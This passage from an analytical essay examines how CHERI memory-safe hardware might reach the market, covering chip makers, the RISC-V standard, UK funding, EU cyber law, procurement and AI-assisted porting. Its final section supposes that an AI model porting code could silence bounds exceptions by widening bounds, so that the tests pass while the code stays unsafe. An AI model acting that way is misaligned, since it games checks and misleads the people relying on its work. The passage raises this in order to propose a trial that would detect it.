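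Later accounts disagree about whether the ICENI chip is still a prototype. Finney's slides from spring 2026 describe it as one, while CHERI Alliance's *ICENI* presents it as production hardware. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, September 2026) reported that SCI had raised £5 million to increase production and had orders worth more than £2 million. Those are the company's own figures, and none of these accounts names a finished product that contains the chip. Most likely, customers can order ICENI and design products around it, but those products aren't on sale yet.

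Codasip sells processor designs, which someone else must build into chips before anyone can use them. In *Announcing the launch of CHERI Alliance*, Black, who runs Codasip, dates the company's first licensable CHERI processor to October 2023. SemiWiki reported that even lead customers would get early access only in the second half of 2024.

In April 2026 Codasip announced that it would sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on security. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that it also plans to offer complete CHERI chips. The American chip maker Onsemi has since bought the low-end business for a reported $14.5 million, taking on 27 of Codasip's roughly 260 employees (Jon Peddie Research, *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million*, 2026). Black says demand for secure designs is growing, particularly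 in defence and critical infrastructure. Jon Peddie Research suspected in April that Codasip couldn't sell the whole company on acceptable terms, and thinks basic processor designs have become hard to make money from. Codasip's future now clearly depends on CHERI, but the company may have changed direction because its old business was failing, so the change is weak evidence that customers want CHERI products.

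OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, which doesn't include CHERI, is already in mass production and ships in Chromebooks. In July OpenTitan (2026) announced that Earl Grey's successor would include CHERI as an option. Design work will continue through the first half of 2027, so chips can't arrive before mid-2027.

Arm's Morello chip includes CHERI, but the compiler developers' proposal *[RFC] Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures* describes it as a prototype and not a commercial product. Arm doesn't appear to have publicly committed to any other CHERI processor. When some advocates of capability systems wrote in 2022 that Arm's recent chips already included CHERI, they meant Morello.

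A few other companies are working on similar chips. ETN's *CHERI voi olla tärkein tietoturvahanke vuosikymmeniin* reported in February 2026 that EnSilica was developing CHERI-compatible custom chips. CHERI also has rivals, such as Dover Microsystems' CoreGuard, which came out of a DARPA programme and checks every instruction against security rules. Turner's *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (2026) presents the founder's case for CoreGuard.

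### Why small chips come first

Adding CHERI to a small processor takes little extra silicon. Orensanz Martinez (2026), in *CHERI Mocha*, gives the size of Ibex, the open processor core that ICENI uses, in thousands of *gate equivalents* (one is the area of a simple logic gate):

| Version of Ibex | Size | Increase over the plain core |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57 | – |
| With conventional memory protection | 81 | 42% |
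| With CHERIoT | 90 | 57% |

A 57 per cent increase sounds prohibitive. But a designer who cares about security would include the conventional protection anyway, and compared with that, CHERIoT makes the core only 11 per cent larger. The core is also just one part of the chip. If it took up 5 per cent of the area and memory and other circuits took up the rest, the whole chip would grow by about half a per cent, plus whatever the tags need. (Orensanz Martinez runs lowRISC, which maintains Ibex, so he has an interest in these numbers looking good.)

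The software is easier too. A company that makes an industrial sensor usually compiles everything that runs on it, whereas a phone has to run apps from thousands of other companies. DSIT thought the best candidate would be an entirely new product, with no old code to adapt. It expected embedded devices to adopt CHERI before telecoms, cars and defence.

Security chips like Earl Grey have the further advantage that their buyers already care about security. The chips hold keys and check a computer's start-up software, so a flaw in one can undermine everything else on the machine.

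Success with small chips won't automatically carry over to large ones. CHERIoT (2024) says its design suits simple processors with tens of kilobytes of memory and would be the wrong approach for a fast multi-core server. lowRISC's Mocha is an open design for a larger chip, but data centre operators can't buy CHERI machines to protect AI models.

### The unfinished standard

A shared standard would let a compiler or operating system support one version of CHERI instead of a different one for each chip maker. RISC-V International, which manages the RISC-V instruction set, has been preparing such a standard. According to *Standardisation Status* (Kurd, 2026), the working group writes the specification, passes an architecture review, and then freezes the text. The public then has about 40 days to comment, and the board of directors votes.

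RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* originally set the freeze for June 2025. Reviewers were still discussing how to organise and name the extensions that October, and RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* records no freeze by March 2026. In May, when the freeze was at least eleven months late, the draft from RISC-V International (2024) was in the "Stable" state, meaning its editors expected few changes but ruled none out.

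The draft covers the basic instruction sets, hybrid code and an extension for CHERIoT. Support for hypervisors, which cloud companies depend on, is still experimental.

SCI based ICENI on CHERIoT 1.0, whose instruction set last changed in December 2024, instead of waiting for the RISC-V standard. The CHERIoT project plans to base version 2.0 on that standard. SCI's choice was sensible for a company that needed a product to sell, but customers who write software for ICENI now may have to recompile and retest it for a later generation.

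### seL4 in cars and defence

seL4 runs on ordinary processors, so nobody has to make a new chip to use it. The Chinese car maker NIO bases part of its vehicle operating system, SkyOS, on seL4, and defence organisations use the kernel to keep networks of different classifications apart. Buyers should still ask which configuration a product uses, since the proofs don't cover all of them.

OKL4, the unverified kernel that Heiser was promoting in 2008, sold far more widely. Its maker reported that more than a billion phones contained the company's kernels. One selling point was that manufacturers could save money by running the radio software and the phone's applications on one processor instead of two. They got isolation between programs as part of the same product.

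### Digital Security by Design

Digital Security by Design, the £70 million British programme behind Morello, was meant to break the deadlock between hardware makers and software developers. It funded the prototype, research and software for it, and seven business-led demonstrations in fields such as e-commerce, cars and utilities. The funding was planned for 2020 to 2024, but the government extended it to 2025.

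According to DSIT, the programme and other government competitions had created a community of 136 companies and an estimated 875 people by 2024. This was progress for a technology previously developed in universities, but it had not led to a fully commercial product by the time of UKRI's final evaluation.

The programme's clearest contribution to a product came from a smaller project called Sunburst. It funded lowRISC to develop the Sonata board, which let engineers try out CHERIoT, and then an open chip design that reused parts of Earl Grey. EEJournal reported that SCI used that design as the foundation for ICENI. SCI might have built a chip without the grant, but it would have had to design or license those parts itself. The cheap open microcontroller therefore got closer to the market than Morello, the fast but expensive prototype, although Morello provided most of the evidence about large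 programs.

Public support continues on a smaller scale. Oliver (2026) reports in *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* that the government has given Wind River a contract to adapt VxWorks, an operating system for safety-critical equipment, to CHERI on RISC-V. A research centre of about 40 people at Cambridge works on the standard and advises companies adopting CHERI (Watson, 2025, *Progress of CHERI*).

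### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could create demand that the British programme couldn't. It covers most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. Today's Startup News wrote that it came into force in September 2026, but it has been law since December 2024 and its duties start in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. This includes products they sold before that date.
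- From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must also limit the attack surface, reduce the harm an attack can do, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

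A company can comply with the Act using ordinary C code if it manages the risks and patches the flaws. The Act doesn't require CHERI, a memory-safe language or formal proofs, and most manufacturers can assess their own products. SCI Semiconductor (2025) promotes CHERIoT as a head start on compliance, which is fair, though buying the chip is not enough to comply.

Demand is more likely to come from the cost of all those updates. Suppose an industrial controller needs eight urgent patches for memory-safety flaws over five years, and each costs £100,000 to write, test and distribute. If CHERI turned six of the eight flaws into crashes that could wait for a routine update, it would save roughly £600,000. Spread over a million devices, the saving is only 60p each, which a more expensive chip could easily cancel out. Spread over 10,000 devices, it is £60 each. The Act therefore gives makers of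 specialised, long-lived equipment a much stronger incentive to adopt CHERI than it gives makers of cheap gadgets.

CHERI wouldn't remove the duty to fix those flaws. If attackers can repeatedly crash a controller in a water plant, the operator will want a patch immediately. AI tools that find more flaws will also increase the number of *known* vulnerabilities, making the 2027 requirement harder to meet for anyone with a large body of old code.

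### Procurement and liability

A government can also create demand by refusing to buy anything less secure, and a large enough order would ease the coordination problem. SCI already reports far more in government contracts (£7.7 million) than in orders (£2 million). DSIT proposed that memory safety be recommended or required in public purchasing, with clear guidance on which approaches count.

Guidance on what satisfies a requirement matters as much as the requirement itself. In 1987 the US government told its agencies to have Orange Book class C2 protection on shared computers by 1992. C2 was a modest class that vendors could reach by adding features such as audit records to ordinary systems. Windows NT 3.5 earned it in 1995, in a configuration without networking. The government got what it had specified, but not a system that could resist a skilled attacker. Vendors today might meet a rule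 that required only "memory-safety protections" by adding heap memory tags with just sixteen possible values.

Liability works after harm has happened, and leaves manufacturers to choose how to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing security update even if it wasn't negligent. However, only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal files. The businesses that lost money in the CrowdStrike outage would still depend on their contracts. A court is also unlikely to call a device defective because it lacks a processor that very few companies sell.

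I would expect procurement to help CHERI sooner than liability, because a buyer can ask for a specific protection before anyone has been harmed.

 Liability could matter more later, once safer chips are common enough for courts to compare a product with them.

### Growing the new system inside the old one

Nobody is going to replace all the world's software at once, so some advocates of capability systems propose a *genetic takeover*, a term from biology. The new system starts inside the old one and works alongside it, and the old one becomes unnecessary only when enough people have moved.

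CheriBSD already lets users move to memory-safe programs one at a time, because it runs them alongside ordinary ones. OSnews' *CheriBSD* lists about 10,000 prebuilt memory-safe packages and more than 260,000 ordinary ones, though the second figure probably has an extra zero, since FreeBSD's whole collection runs to tens of thousands. Similarly, an seL4 system can keep an old Linux system confined while developers move its critical parts out.

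A secure computer that runs the same programs more slowly probably needs an advantage besides security, as OKL4 had, to replace conventional computers. The usual precedent is the personal computer, which was first used alongside the mainframe and then took over much of its work, but people bought PCs because they were cheap and did new things. Customers removing the old half of a mixed system would be a sign that the new half is taking over. If the Linux machine is still there after three product generations and still holds the valuable data, the new system has become a permanent addition to the old one.

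### Replacing equipment as it wears out

Computer owners could choose safer hardware whenever they replace a machine. Building codes improve earthquake safety in a similar way, by requiring stronger construction when somebody builds or renovates rather than ordering owners to demolish every house that might fall down.

Earl Grey 2 would suit this approach. Customers with certified software could keep using the conventional protection, while new customers could use CHERI from the start. The chip would be about the same size as the old one. The number of customers who switch CHERI on will show how well the approach works.

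Replacement is slow, however. If equipment lasts 12 years and owners replace a twelfth of it each year, half is still old after six years. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker also looks for the weakest target. Eftimakis, in *AI has compressed the attack timeline*, argues that AI has left little time for this kind of change. He works for the CHERI Alliance, but the slow rate of replacement supports his argument for equipment that lasts a decade or more. Owners could reduce their risk sooner by replacing the most exposed machines first.

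### Markets that punish flaws at once

Cryptocurrency businesses have an unusually strong reason to adopt secure designs, and some have. MetaMask, a popular wallet, for example, runs outside developers' extensions in a restricted form of JavaScript based on object capabilities, so each extension has only the access the wallet grants it.

Thefts have continued despite safer tools. In May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus's code was written in Move, a language designed to prevent common mistakes with digital assets, but a faulty overflow check in a math library let the attacker withdraw large sums after depositing almost nothing. The blockchain's operators then froze much of the money, although losses on a blockchain are in theory final.

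This route will work only if services with stronger designs lose measurably less to attacks than comparable services, and if companies outside cryptocurrency adopt the same tools. MetaMask's use of object capabilities is a start toward wider adoption, since ordinary websites also run code from many suppliers.

### Companies that control both chip and software

A company that designs its own processors and writes its own operating system can put a new protection into its products without waiting for other companies. Apple's memory tagging reached customers this way. The CHERI Alliance lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the organisations contributing to CHERI, but none of them has announced a consumer product that uses it. Microsoft developed the CHERIoT version of Ibex, and Kalkine Media's *SCI Semiconductor announces global-first CHERI enabled devices and Early Access Program* quotes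 the company as saying it was happy to see the design in production silicon, in this case SCI's. According to Moore, Google's researchers were releasing an open design for a machine-learning accelerator with CHERI.

These companies could first use CHERI in a component that customers never see, such as a security chip or a battery controller. These components don't run outside apps, so customers' existing apps would keep working. A CHERI core in one mass-market device would be better evidence than memberships and research projects.

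### Porting with AI

AI models could help programmers find and change the few lines that stop a program from running on CHERI, because a model can use the compiler's warnings and the processor's exceptions to locate those lines and check whether its changes worked. Suppose phone software needs a million changed lines. If programmers spent an hour on each, the work would take about 600 person-years. If a model made the changes and people spent six minutes checking each one, it would take about 60 person-years.

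There is little public evidence yet of AI doing this for CHERI on a large program. DARPA's TRACTOR programme is funding research on a related problem, translating C into Rust automatically.

A model might remove the exceptions without making the program safe, because the easiest way to stop a bounds exception is often to widen the bounds. The program then passes its tests, but an overflow can reach neighbouring data, as it can between Ruby objects on the same page. A convincing trial would therefore plant known overflows in the ported program, count how many the processor stopped, and report how long people spent reviewing the model's changes.
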